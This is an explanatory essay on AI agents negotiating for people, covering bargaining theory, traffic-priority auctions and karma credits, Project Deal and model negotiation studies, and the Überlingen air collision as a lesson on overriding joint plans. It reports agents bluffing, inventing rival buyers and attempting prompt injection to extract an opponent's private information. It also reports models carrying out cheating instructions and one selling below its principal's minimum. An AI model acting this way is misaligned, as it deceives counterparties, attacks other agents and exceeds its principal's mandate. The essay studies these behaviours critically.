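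One of those sources told the newspaper that Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The company is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user, and how to make agents sceptical of their opponents without making them paranoid. It has also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a written mandate would give the user with the flexible target something to check the agent's "non-negotiable" against.

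The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. But under the official comment, statements about how much something is worth or what settlement a client would accept are, by convention, usually not considered statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore call a price unacceptable when the client would accept it.

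By this standard, an agent that falsely calls a target non-negotiable may not wrong the other side. It does wrong its own user if the user has told it not to do this, as in the example above. Inventing a rival buyer is harder to excuse, because the existence of another buyer is a fact the other side will rely on. In some of Pan and colleagues' runs, agents threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none.

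Machines should arguably be held to a stricter standard than lawyers. The convention about bluffing works because experienced negotiators expect bluffs and discount what they hear, but an agent's opponent may be an ordinary person who believes what it says. Also, if one widely used model calls every target non-negotiable, other agents will learn to ignore the phrase, and a seller who really can't go below €100 won't be able to convince a buyer's agent. Some deals that would have suited both sides will then fail.

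The opposite view is that neither agent needs to look after the other's principal, because each side has its own representative. Courts in many countries work roughly like this, and an agent that also weighs its opponent's interests may serve nobody well. This argument is much weaker if one side has no agent or a far worse one. It also doesn't justify attacks on the other agent, which are closer to bribing the other side's lawyer than to bluffing. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and in one of them an agent tried to get private information out of its opponent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that another model will read.

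An agent can also be too generous with what belongs to its principal. In Project Swap, according to 凤凰网科技, some of the more cooperative agents accepted lower-ranked books so that everybody would get one. Many participants might have approved, because they were colleagues and the organisers wanted everyone to go home with a book. But giving up a better book is a concession, and the mandate should specify whether the agent may make it, since a principal who would gladly make concessions to a colleague may not want to make them to a car dealer.

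In traffic, an agent has some duties to the other side that do not depend on its mandate. Ben can give up his own place in the queue, but he can't authorise his agent to accept a dangerous gap, because Ana would bear part of the risk. A cyclist without an agent is worse off, because nobody in the negotiation represents them. This is a good reason to set safety margins in the shared rules rather than leave them to each agent's idea of fairness.

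### How delegating changes what people ask for

People may want, or at least ask for, different things when a machine acts for them than when they act for themselves. So far we have taken the principal's wishes as given and considered only how well the agent learns and pursues them.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, had participants make choices about cars in which their comfort conflicted with the good of the environment, such as whether to run the air conditioning. To see why this is a dilemma, suppose that air conditioning is worth 3 points to the person who uses it, and that its pollution takes 1 point from each of four people, including the user. Whatever the other three do, each person gains 2 by switching it on. But if all four do so, each gains 3 and loses 4, which leaves them worse off than if nobody had.

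Participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance cooperated more than those who made the choices as if driving themselves. De Melo and colleagues attribute this to distance from the immediate reward, which makes people think more about wider goals. For example, it is easier to forgo air conditioning tomorrow than when you are already hot. The researchers also found evidence of the effect in a task without vehicles, and found that people's past experience influenced what they programmed.

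The results in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) are much less encouraging. In the main task, people watched die rolls and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine. Those who wrote explicit rules for what it should report for each roll cheated somewhat more than people who reported for themselves. Those who only set a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, cheated far more, and fewer than one in six stayed honest.

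A likely reason is that a vague goal lets people benefit from a lie without telling it or even spelling it out. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid knowing that this is cheating, whereas someone who moves a slider towards profit can leave the details to the machine. In further experiments, people gave written instructions to human agents or to language models, and the models were far more likely to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. An obedient machine therefore removes the protection that the other side gets when a human agent refuses to cheat. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more or less often.

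These results are compatible. When people delegate, they decide some time before the reward arrives, which can weaken the temptation to be selfish. Delegation can also distance them from any wrongdoing, which can make dishonesty easier. In the vehicle experiments, people had to choose between the cooperative and the selfish action, so they benefited from deciding early but could not use vagueness as an excuse. With the slider, they could choose profit without stating the dishonest action.

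That can't be the whole explanation, because even explicit rules led to some extra cheating in the die-roll task. The experiments also tested different kinds of behaviour. Running the air conditioning is selfish and harms others in the group but involves no lie, whereas a false report about a die roll costs only the experimenters money. Cooperation and honesty might respond differently to delegation even if people gave instructions in the same way.

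If the form of the instruction does matter, it matters for personal mobility agents. A driver who sets a vague goal such as "Be more assertive in light traffic" never has to picture the person left waiting on the slip road, but "Don't let anyone in if it delays me by more than two seconds" might make the same driver think again. Learning from overrides could also undo the advantage of deciding in advance, because drivers override the agent when someone is trying to squeeze in and the immediate reward of keeping them out is most tempting. An agent that updates its preference model after each override would gradually replace the considerate policy Ben chose in advance with the impatience he shows at the merge.

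## How agents bargain when their principals' interests conflict

An agent that understands Ben perfectly must still negotiate with Ana's agent, which may be seeking the same gap in traffic for her. Ben and Ana would both rather go first, just as a buyer and a seller want different prices. When interests conflict in this way, each agent may hold out for better terms, bluff about what it would accept, or misreport how much its principal cares about the outcome.

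Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a protocol to the rules of chess, and a strategy to how a player chooses moves. When interests conflict, two agents can follow the same protocol and get very different results because one has the better strategy.

### What each side gets without a deal

Suppose Tom's agent wants to buy a bicycle from Sara's agent. Sara would accept €40 or more, and Tom would pay up to €100. (Economists call these limits *reservation prices*.) Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. They therefore have €60 to divide, but the limits alone don't determine how much each gets.

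A natural starting point is what happens if the talks fail. An agent's *fallback* is the safe behaviour it adopts when there is no agreement, such as walking away from a sale or staying in its lane. The *fallback payoff* is what its principal gets in that case. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallback payoffs. For a bicycle sold at price *p*, the product is

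(*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*).

At €50 the product of the two sides' gains is 10 × 50 = 500, and at €70 it is 30 × 30 = 900, the highest possible value. The *Nash bargaining solution* is therefore €70, which divides the gain equally. Nash derived the formula from a few conditions, including that the solution should leave no gain unclaimed and should not change if one side measures its payoffs in different units.

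If another buyer offers Sara €60, her fallback payoff rises and the solution moves to €80, although the bicycle hasn't changed. An agent therefore has a reason to invent a rival buyer, as some did in experiments by Pan and colleagues.

The formula also applies to the merge game, in which going first is worth 3 and going second is worth 1. If a stand-off is worth 0 to both drivers, a fair coin toss gives each an average of 2. The product is 4, compared with 3 if the same car always goes first. But the car on the slip road must stop when the road runs out, which might make a stand-off worth −1 to its driver. If the motorway car goes first with probability *x*, its driver gains an average of 1 + 2*x* compared with a stand-off, and the slip-road driver gains 4 − 2*x*. The product is highest when *x* is 0.75, so the slip-road driver waits three times out of four because that driver has more to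 lose from a stand-off. The Nash solution reflects any advantage that one side already has, so it can be a poor guide to fairness.

### Bluffing about the limit

These calculations assume that both agents' limits are known. Suppose a platform asked each agent for its limit and set the price halfway between the two. Tom's agent could report €80 instead of €100 and save him €10. Sara's agent has a similar reason to report more than €40. If both misstate their limits by too much, Tom and Sara lose the sale.

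The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of bargaining in 1983. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100. In one equilibrium, a seller with limit *s* asks for ⅔*s* + 25 and a buyer with limit *b* offers ⅔*b* + 8.33. If the limits are €40 and €60, the seller asks for €51.67 and the buyer offers €48.33, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at €50. Every deal with less than €25 to share fails, which wastes about 16% of the possible gains. In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in general no set of rules can eliminate such waste if limits are private, taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade.

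Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a similar trade-off when agents declare how much their goals are worth. Of the two mechanisms they compared, the strict one was more stable and the tolerant one more efficient.

Agents can also miss a deal when both follow the same fairness rule. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses agents that apply the same rule to different estimates. Suppose Sara's agent estimates from data about similar buyers that the bicycle is worth €100 to Tom, while Tom's agent estimates €80. Both have instructions to split the gain equally. Sara's agent calculates a price of €70 and Tom's agent calculates €60, so if neither may accept less than what it considers half the gain, there is no sale. Proof that Sara's agent follows the equal-split rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the bicycle's value to Tom. In Xie's model, verification can make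 a deal possible only if it covers the point in dispute.

### Why patience and speed become power

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the haggling itself, which Nash's formula leaves out. Two agents take turns proposing a division. The agent who receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the negotiation, or rejects it and makes the next one. Agents value money less the later they receive it. If an agent's *discount factor* is 0.9, €10 in the next round is worth €9 to it now, so a higher discount factor means more patience.

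The best proposal offers the other side exactly what it could get by rejecting and waiting. Let *x* be the first agent's share when it proposes, and *y* the second agent's share when it proposes. If their discount factors are *d*1 and *d*2, then

1 − *x* = *d*2·*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*1·*x*.

Combining these gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − *d*2) / (1 − *d*1·*d*2).

| First proposer's discount factor | Other agent's discount factor | First proposer's share |
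| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.526 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.714 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.357 |

Between equally patient agents, the first proposer gets slightly more than half. Patience matters more than going first here. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 facing one with 0.8 gets 71% if it proposes first and 64% if it doesn't.

Haggling doesn't tire or embarrass software, so it can hold out when a person might give in. But the principal bears much of the harm from delay. If Sara needs the money for Friday's rent, she needs a deal by then, however long her agent could keep negotiating.

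Machines can also exchange offers very quickly, which removes most of the advantage of going first because a rejection causes almost no delay. The more patient agent still has an advantage. If the agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 exchanged offers almost instantly instead of once a round, the more patient one would get about 68%.

A difference in speed between the agents can matter even more. Suppose each second of delay reduces the remaining value to both principals by 1%, and one agent needs one second to prepare a counter-offer while the other needs ten. The slower agent loses more by rejecting an offer because it takes longer to make its own. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99¹⁰, the formula gives the faster agent about 91% of the gain if it proposes first and 90% if it doesn't. A person typing replies to a program could be in the slower agent's position, though a few seconds'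 delay would matter very little in the sale of a second-hand bicycle.

The agents in Rubinstein's model agree on the first proposal because they know each other's patience, which real agents have to guess. Patience still appears to help in practice. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But language models may not use such advantages well. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that people adapted to the situation, whereas the models made extreme offers regardless of which side had more leverage.

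Whether patience helps also depends on the protocol. Ana's tolerance for delay would help her haggle over a bicycle, but it lost her first place at the merge because the agents used it to decide who should yield.

### Auctioning the first place

Two cars that meet at a merge have little time to haggle, but each agent could submit a single bid for the first place. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose going first would save three seconds, which are worth 4 cents to the driver of car A and 1.5 cents to the driver of car B. If both agents bid these values, A goes first and pays 1.5 cents. (The amounts are plausible for a short wait. *Comparative Analysis of Economic Instruments in Intersection Operation* (2020) uses a median value of time of $30 an hour, or about 0.8 cents a second.)

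In a single auction, neither agent can do better by misreporting its value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If B bid 5 cents, it would win but pay 4 cents for something worth 1.5. If A bid 3, it would still win and pay 1.5, and if it bid 1, it would lose a place worth more to it than the price. The agents therefore don't need to guess each other's values.

Repeated auctions are harder to design. As *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) points out, a design that rewards truthful bidding in one round may not do so when cars keep arriving. Suppose going now is worth 4 cents to A's driver, and A expects to get the next place, worth 3 cents, for nothing. Going now is then worth only 1 cent more than waiting, so A should bid 1 cent instead of 4, and B will go first. A low bidder could also keep losing as new cars arrive.

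In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), Vasirani and Ossowski added auctions to the kind of intersection manager Dresner and Stone had designed. In their simulations, high bidders usually had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Each car bid for a bundle of spaces and times, which made second-price payments hard to calculate. Winners therefore paid what they had bid, which gives agents a reason to bid less than the true value. Money also had a limited effect. As *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) explains, even a driver with an unlimited budget can be stuck behind a slower, poorer one. Some auctions therefore let the cars further back contribute to the front car's bid.

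A more serious objection is that poorer people would always wait. A bid measures how much money someone will give up, and 4 cents means less to a rich driver than to a poor one. Compared with a free coin toss, the auction helps A and harms B.

| Method | Average gain to A's driver | Average gain to B's driver | Paid to the road operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free coin toss | 2 cents | 0.75 cents | 0 |
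| Second-price auction | 2.5 cents | 0 | 1.5 cents |
| Auction in which the winner pays the loser | 2.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 0 |

*Comparative Analysis of Economic Instruments in Intersection Operation* concludes that drivers whose value of time is at or below the median would prefer traditional control to a second-price auction.

To address this, the auction could pay the loser for waiting, as in several schemes reviewed in *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), but B's own bid would then set B's compensation. If B's agent guesses that A will bid about 4 cents, it can bid 3.9 and collect 3.9. The auction then no longer rewards truthful bidding, and a clever agent has an advantage again.

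### Credits that money cannot buy

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposes another approach, in which cars at intersections bid with *karma*, a non-tradable credit that they earn by giving way. When two cars meet, the higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other. If A and B have six credits each and bid four and one, A goes first and keeps two credits, while B now has ten to use when its own driver is late. The total number of credits stays the same, and the paper suggests that a blockchain could keep the accounts without a referee at each intersection.

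Credits can only be used to go first later. A driver who bids high on an ordinary day will have fewer left for an urgent one, so the driver's agent has a reason to save them.

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods, with each driver in a hurry half the time. They calculated bidding strategies that no car would gain by abandoning on its own. With a discount factor of 0.85, the cars did almost as well as under a central controller that knew which drivers were in a hurry, in both the average burden of delay and how evenly the cars shared it. Cars that gave the future no weight bid all their credits whenever their drivers were in a hurry, which gave poor results, though still better than choosing at random.

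In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) simulated a population in which half the drivers were much more patient than the rest. The patient drivers built up larger credit balances and went first more often, though the difference was fairly small. A progressive tax on balances, with the revenue shared equally among all drivers, was an effective remedy.

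In the same simulations, most drivers were in a hurry 10% of the time, but a tenth of them were in a hurry half the time. This group went first in about 44% of its encounters, whereas a controller that always served the more urgent driver would have let it go first in 68%. Karma therefore gives no extra priority to drivers who always claim to be late, even if the claim is true, as it would be for a nurse who has to hurry between patients all day. The designer could give people like the nurse extra credits, but would then have to decide who deserves them.

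People seem to manage karma reasonably well. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, by Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), 400 people recruited online played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each started with nine credits and bid against a random, anonymous opponent in every round. About 90% did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped taking part. The gains were smaller than theory predicted, mainly because people bid too much when they weren't in a hurry. A software agent could avoid this mistake if it knew how urgent each trip was.

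Food banks in the United States already use a similar system to bid for donated food, and it has increased participation. Using such a system on roads would be harder. *CARMA* (2022), which proposes karma for managing congestion, concedes that the bidding is difficult to implement and less intuitive for commuters than other policies. A tourist who drives through a city once has no reason to save credits, and a cyclist without an agent cannot bid or earn credits.

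### Project Deal

Auctions and karma limit what an agent can do to a bid. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the agents could haggle freely over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude in interviews of less than ten minutes what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and bargained on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting their principals again. (Whether such deals are legally binding is a separate question, discussed under liability below.)

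Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and people later met to exchange the goods.

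Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the estimated price differences might be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

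Asking an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they set higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it did not pay less. As in Project Swap, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but the sample is too small to tell whether this reflects a real preference or chance. The seller of the folding bike might think $38 is fair without knowing that a better agent could get $65.

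The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic deliberately kept from being especially competitive, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The price differences might be larger between strangers, or between a company and its customers. They were much smaller in the retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, where buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more. In one case, though, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer had hoped to spend $500.

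### How some agents get better prices

Bergemann and colleagues studied the haggling more closely in 15,000 simulated negotiations. Five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, over the same 600 products. Each agent had a secret price limit. For 400 products, a deal could benefit both sides. For the other 200, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the agents should have walked away. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. The table gives each model's average share of the gain in negotiations where both sides could benefit and they reached a deal.

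| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

o3 negotiated hard and still completed the largest share of possible deals, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the others, and then made larger concessions than any other model. As a buyer, it conceded the least. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer and negotiated for the fewest rounds, yet it completed only 86.4% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro did lose deals by holding out. It conceded slowly as a seller and had the lowest completion rate in that role (91.7%).

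A stronger agent can also push a weaker one into a deal its principal did not authorize. When o3 was the buyer and no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum price in 11.5% of cases, leaving its principal worse off than with no agent.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to negotiate. Imitating recorded negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but one model then completed fewer than half of the possible deals when it was the seller. A second stage of training, which rewarded the models for results, restored the deals but lost the extra gain, because walking away earned no more reward than accepting a loss. How hard an agent bargains can therefore depend on how its developer scored it during training, which its principal will probably never see.

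The negotiations covered only consumer goods, and the models did not bargain with people. The results link certain tactics to success but don't prove that the tactics caused it. They also seem to conflict with the results of Vaccaro's competition, in which entrants wrote and refined their agents' instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warm agents in that competition did better on every main measure, although dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. One possible explanation is that warmth concerns how an agent talks, while o3's advantage came from its prices, and a friendly agent can still open at three times its limit.

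That competition also suggests that instructions can matter after all. Perhaps carefully tested instructions change how an agent bargains in a way that telling it to "negotiate hard" does not.

### Whether unequal agents make a deal unfair

When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 88.4% of the gain on average. If Sara's agent took the same share of the €60 gain from the bicycle sale, the price would be about €93, leaving Sara with €53 of the gain and Tom with €7. Tom would still be better off than without the bicycle, and nobody would have forced him to buy it. People have always differed in how well they haggle or in what lawyer they can afford, and we don't usually call every resulting contract unfair.

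But Tom's €7 only shows that the deal was better for him than no deal. A better outside offer or greater patience at least reflects something about Sara's situation, whereas this advantage comes from the software. If better agents cost more, richer people will pay less for the same goods. A difference of $2.45 per purchase would add up to $490 a year for someone who makes 200 such purchases. Project Deal also suggests that Tom might not know his agent was weak, in which case he would have no reason to replace it.

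The imbalance could be greater between companies and consumers, because a company can spread the cost of an excellent agent over thousands of sales. Negotiating without an agent may not help the customer, since *PieArena* (2026) found that leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students, and most shoppers don't have that training. Even so, an agent that adjusts its prices to each customer doesn't harm every customer. Xie cites a field experiment in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price and cut consumers' total gains by 23%, although more than 60% of customers paid less.

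A gap in ability between the agents doesn't seem enough to make a deal unfair. The case for calling it unfair is much stronger when the weaker side doesn't know about the gap or can't do anything about it, especially if the same people lose repeatedly. Platforms could address part of the problem by telling people which model represents each side, or by giving both sides the same one.

They could also choose a protocol that leaves little room for skill. In a one-round second-price auction, a simple agent that bids its principal's true value does as well as the most capable model. For the bicycle, the platform could name a price without knowing either limit and let each agent answer only yes or no, so that neither could gain by bluffing. A fixed price loses some deals because it will sometimes suit only one side. If limits are spread evenly between €0 and €100, a fixed price of €50 achieves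 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

That may be a reasonable tradeoff to protect people with weak agents, but the companies that supply the agents may not accept it. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, asks who will protect users' interests if companies set the rules. A company that charges more for a better negotiator has little reason to choose rules under which a cheap one does just as well.

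## What happens when one person overrules a joint plan

An *override* is a human action that replaces or cancels what an agent has decided or agreed. How much harm it can do depends largely on how far the other side has begun to rely on the agreement. A shopper who dislikes the price an agent has agreed may be able to back out, and the seller loses a sale. It is harder for a driver to take back a gap that the car's agent has granted, because the other car may already be moving into it.

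### Four ways to overrule an agent

Suppose car A wants to change lanes in front of car B, and Ben is in car B.

| What Ben does | Example | What car A has done by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses a proposal | Tells his agent not to make room | Nothing |
| Cancels before action | Withdraws after his agent has accepted | Stopped looking for another gap |
| Takes over during action | Speeds up while A is moving across | Started to leave its own lane |
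| Changes the standing policy | Tells his agent never to let anyone in | Nothing, unless a manoeuvre is under way |

If the other driver refuses, there is no joint plan, and A stays in its lane. Cancelling may make A miss another gap, but it endangers nobody if A learns of it before moving. Taking over is dangerous because A may be halfway across with nowhere to go.

A change of policy affects the most encounters but is usually harmless in each one, since Ben's agent will refuse future requests before anyone relies on it. But a new policy that took effect halfway through a lane change would amount to taking over. An agent should therefore complete or safely abandon its current agreements before applying new instructions.

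### The argument against one-sided overrides

The case for restricting overrides has three steps:

1. A joint plan is safe only if both sides follow it.
2. The person who overrules the plan cannot tell the person on the other side.
3. An action that would be safe on its own can therefore be dangerous, because the other side is still following the plan.

A collision between two airliners in 2002 shows how this can happen, and also where the argument needs correcting.

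### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. Both aircraft had TCAS II, and investigators found no sign that either system malfunctioned. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation.

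The aircraft were both at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; "Climb, climb" | "Descend, descend" | Finishes the order |
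| 21:35:03 | Still descending | Beginning to descend | Repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | | "Increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | "Increase climb" | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew were just starting to descend when their computer advised a climb. A copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the computer's advice. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's second order seemed to confirm it. The Boeing's computer had advised its crew to descend because their plane was about 50 feet lower, and they did.

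Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If one had descended that far while the other stayed level, they would have passed with more than the normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet. Because both descended, they stayed within about 100 feet of the same altitude, too close for the computers' reversal logic to take effect.

There were two plans, so it is a little misleading to say that the Tupolev's crew overruled the joint plan. The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, and the instructor had already called for that descent when the computers issued a different plan. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it, but each followed a different one.

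### Why the crew was not the only cause

The crew's documents did not clearly rank the two instructions. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against opposite manoeuvres in one document but in another left pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict.

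The pilots had completed TCAS training, but their airline had no suitable simulator for them to practise in. The BFU suggests that the instructor may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that the Boeing's crew would normally receive the complementary advisory. The recordings did not show which explanation was right.

To separate the aircraft at a normal rate of descent, the controller should have given his order at least a minute earlier. But he was working alone at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested in a lounge. Managers had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years. He was also trying to telephone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed arrival, but a fault in the backup telephone system stopped him from getting through.

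Maintenance that night had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on the controller's screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich but could not get through. The Zurich controller then gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the Boeing, so they looked for it to the right, although it was on their left.

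The BFU lists the late order and the Tupolev's continued descent as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and poor staffing as systemic ones. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, puts more emphasis on how badly the organisation had prepared for the maintenance. It also found that the Swiss authorities had missed opportunities to learn from two earlier near misses.

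### How well the argument holds up

A joint plan can be safe even if only one side follows it. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored the advisory and stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed safely below. The corridor robots described earlier can also cope with an operator who drives straight ahead, as long as the other robot has room to move. A person who does nothing may only remove their own side's contribution to the plan, but a person who does the opposite of their instructions can also cancel the other side's.

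The two crews could also communicate, since they were on the same radio frequency. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision. They could not easily have reported it earlier, because the copilot was away from his seat when the advisory came and the controller was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev. Nobody on the Tupolev reacted to the report. The second step of the argument should therefore say that people cannot tell each other *in time*, which may be true even if they have a radio.

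The computers were in contact throughout, but their messages described the advisories rather than what the pilots were doing. The Tupolev's computer was still advising a climb when the two planes collided.

The argument also leaves out what the person overruling the plan knows about it. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" isn't told that another crew is hearing "Descend, descend". A pilot who takes the advisory for a second opinion about their own aircraft may reasonably prefer the controller's. That choice would be harder if the pilot knew that the other aircraft was about to descend too.

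### Why advisories now outrank controllers

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller tells them before, during or after it. ICAO has since adopted this rule. Pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. (Crews still often respond incorrectly, as the radar data discussed earlier show.)

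The rule works partly because it gives every crew the same ranking, much as the address rule gives both computers the same answer. Always putting the controller first would also have prevented the two crews from following different plans. But TCAS exists for when air traffic control has failed, so that rule would remove its protection just when crews need it.

The computers at Überlingen also had better information than the controller. They recalculated every second, while his radar picture took 12 seconds to refresh. He did not know that either crew had received an advisory, because no automatic link passed this information to the ground. ICAO already told controllers not to interfere once a pilot had reported an advisory, but he had not heard the report.

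The exception covers dangers such as hitting the ground. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS. But a good reason not to follow an advisory is rarely a reason to do the opposite. German guidance from 2000 already made this distinction. It allowed a pilot who could see the other aircraft to decide that no manoeuvre was necessary, but warned against ever going the opposite way, because the system might be coordinating with the other aircraft without the pilot's knowledge.

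Even seeing the other aircraft is not always enough to avoid a collision. The Tupolev's commander spotted the Boeing almost a minute before impact, but on a dark night with no visible horizon, nobody on board could reliably judge its altitude or path by eye.

### The case for letting people overrule machines

A joint plan may be dangerous even if both sides follow it, because machines can miss hazards that people see. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, so an advisory to climb could send a crew towards a light aircraft that only they have noticed. In the telepresence experiments, people knew about potholes that the robot's sensors could not detect.

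There is also an objection in principle to forbidding every override as too dangerous. Ben would have a right to overrule his agent but could never use it, and other people would still hold him responsible for a car he couldn't control.

A right to overrule is useful only if people can tell when to use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one advisory in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and that pilots recognise 90% of those but also wrongly distrust 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 advisories, they would correctly reject 90 and wrongly reject 999. Even perceptive pilots can therefore make about eleven wrong overrides for every right one if the machine is reliable enough. If one advisory in ten were wrong, the same pilots would make ten right overrides for every wrong one. A strict rule against overriding therefore makes more sense for a mature system such as TCAS than for a new and unreliable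 one.

The right to overrule a plan can also be limited and still be useful. Ben can refuse any request, change his policy whenever he likes, and cancel an agreement until A relies on it. Even during the manoeuvre, he can do anything that leaves A its gap, such as slowing down more than planned or moving into another lane. Similarly, a TCAS message rules out a direction but does not specify an exact manoeuvre. The limit on overriding should therefore protect what the other side is relying on, rather than every detail of the plan.

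This does not help if the hazard leaves no option except breaking the promise. If a lorry is about to hit Ben from behind, he may need the space he has just given away. The two cars then need a new plan.

### Making it safer to withdraw

When Ben overrides the plan by pressing the accelerator, his car could immediately send A a cancellation, even if Ben doesn't know an agreement exists. Some lane-change protocols include such a message. The BFU found that TCAS equipment could already send advisories to air traffic control automatically, but nobody had activated this function at the time of the collision. According to the *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, ICAO later received a recommendation to introduce it.

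Since messages can get lost, A also has to watch what B does. Once it detects an override, it should stop counting on B's cooperation and replan as if B had no agent. This works only if A still has enough time and room to avoid B without B's help, so withdrawing from the plan needs a deadline.

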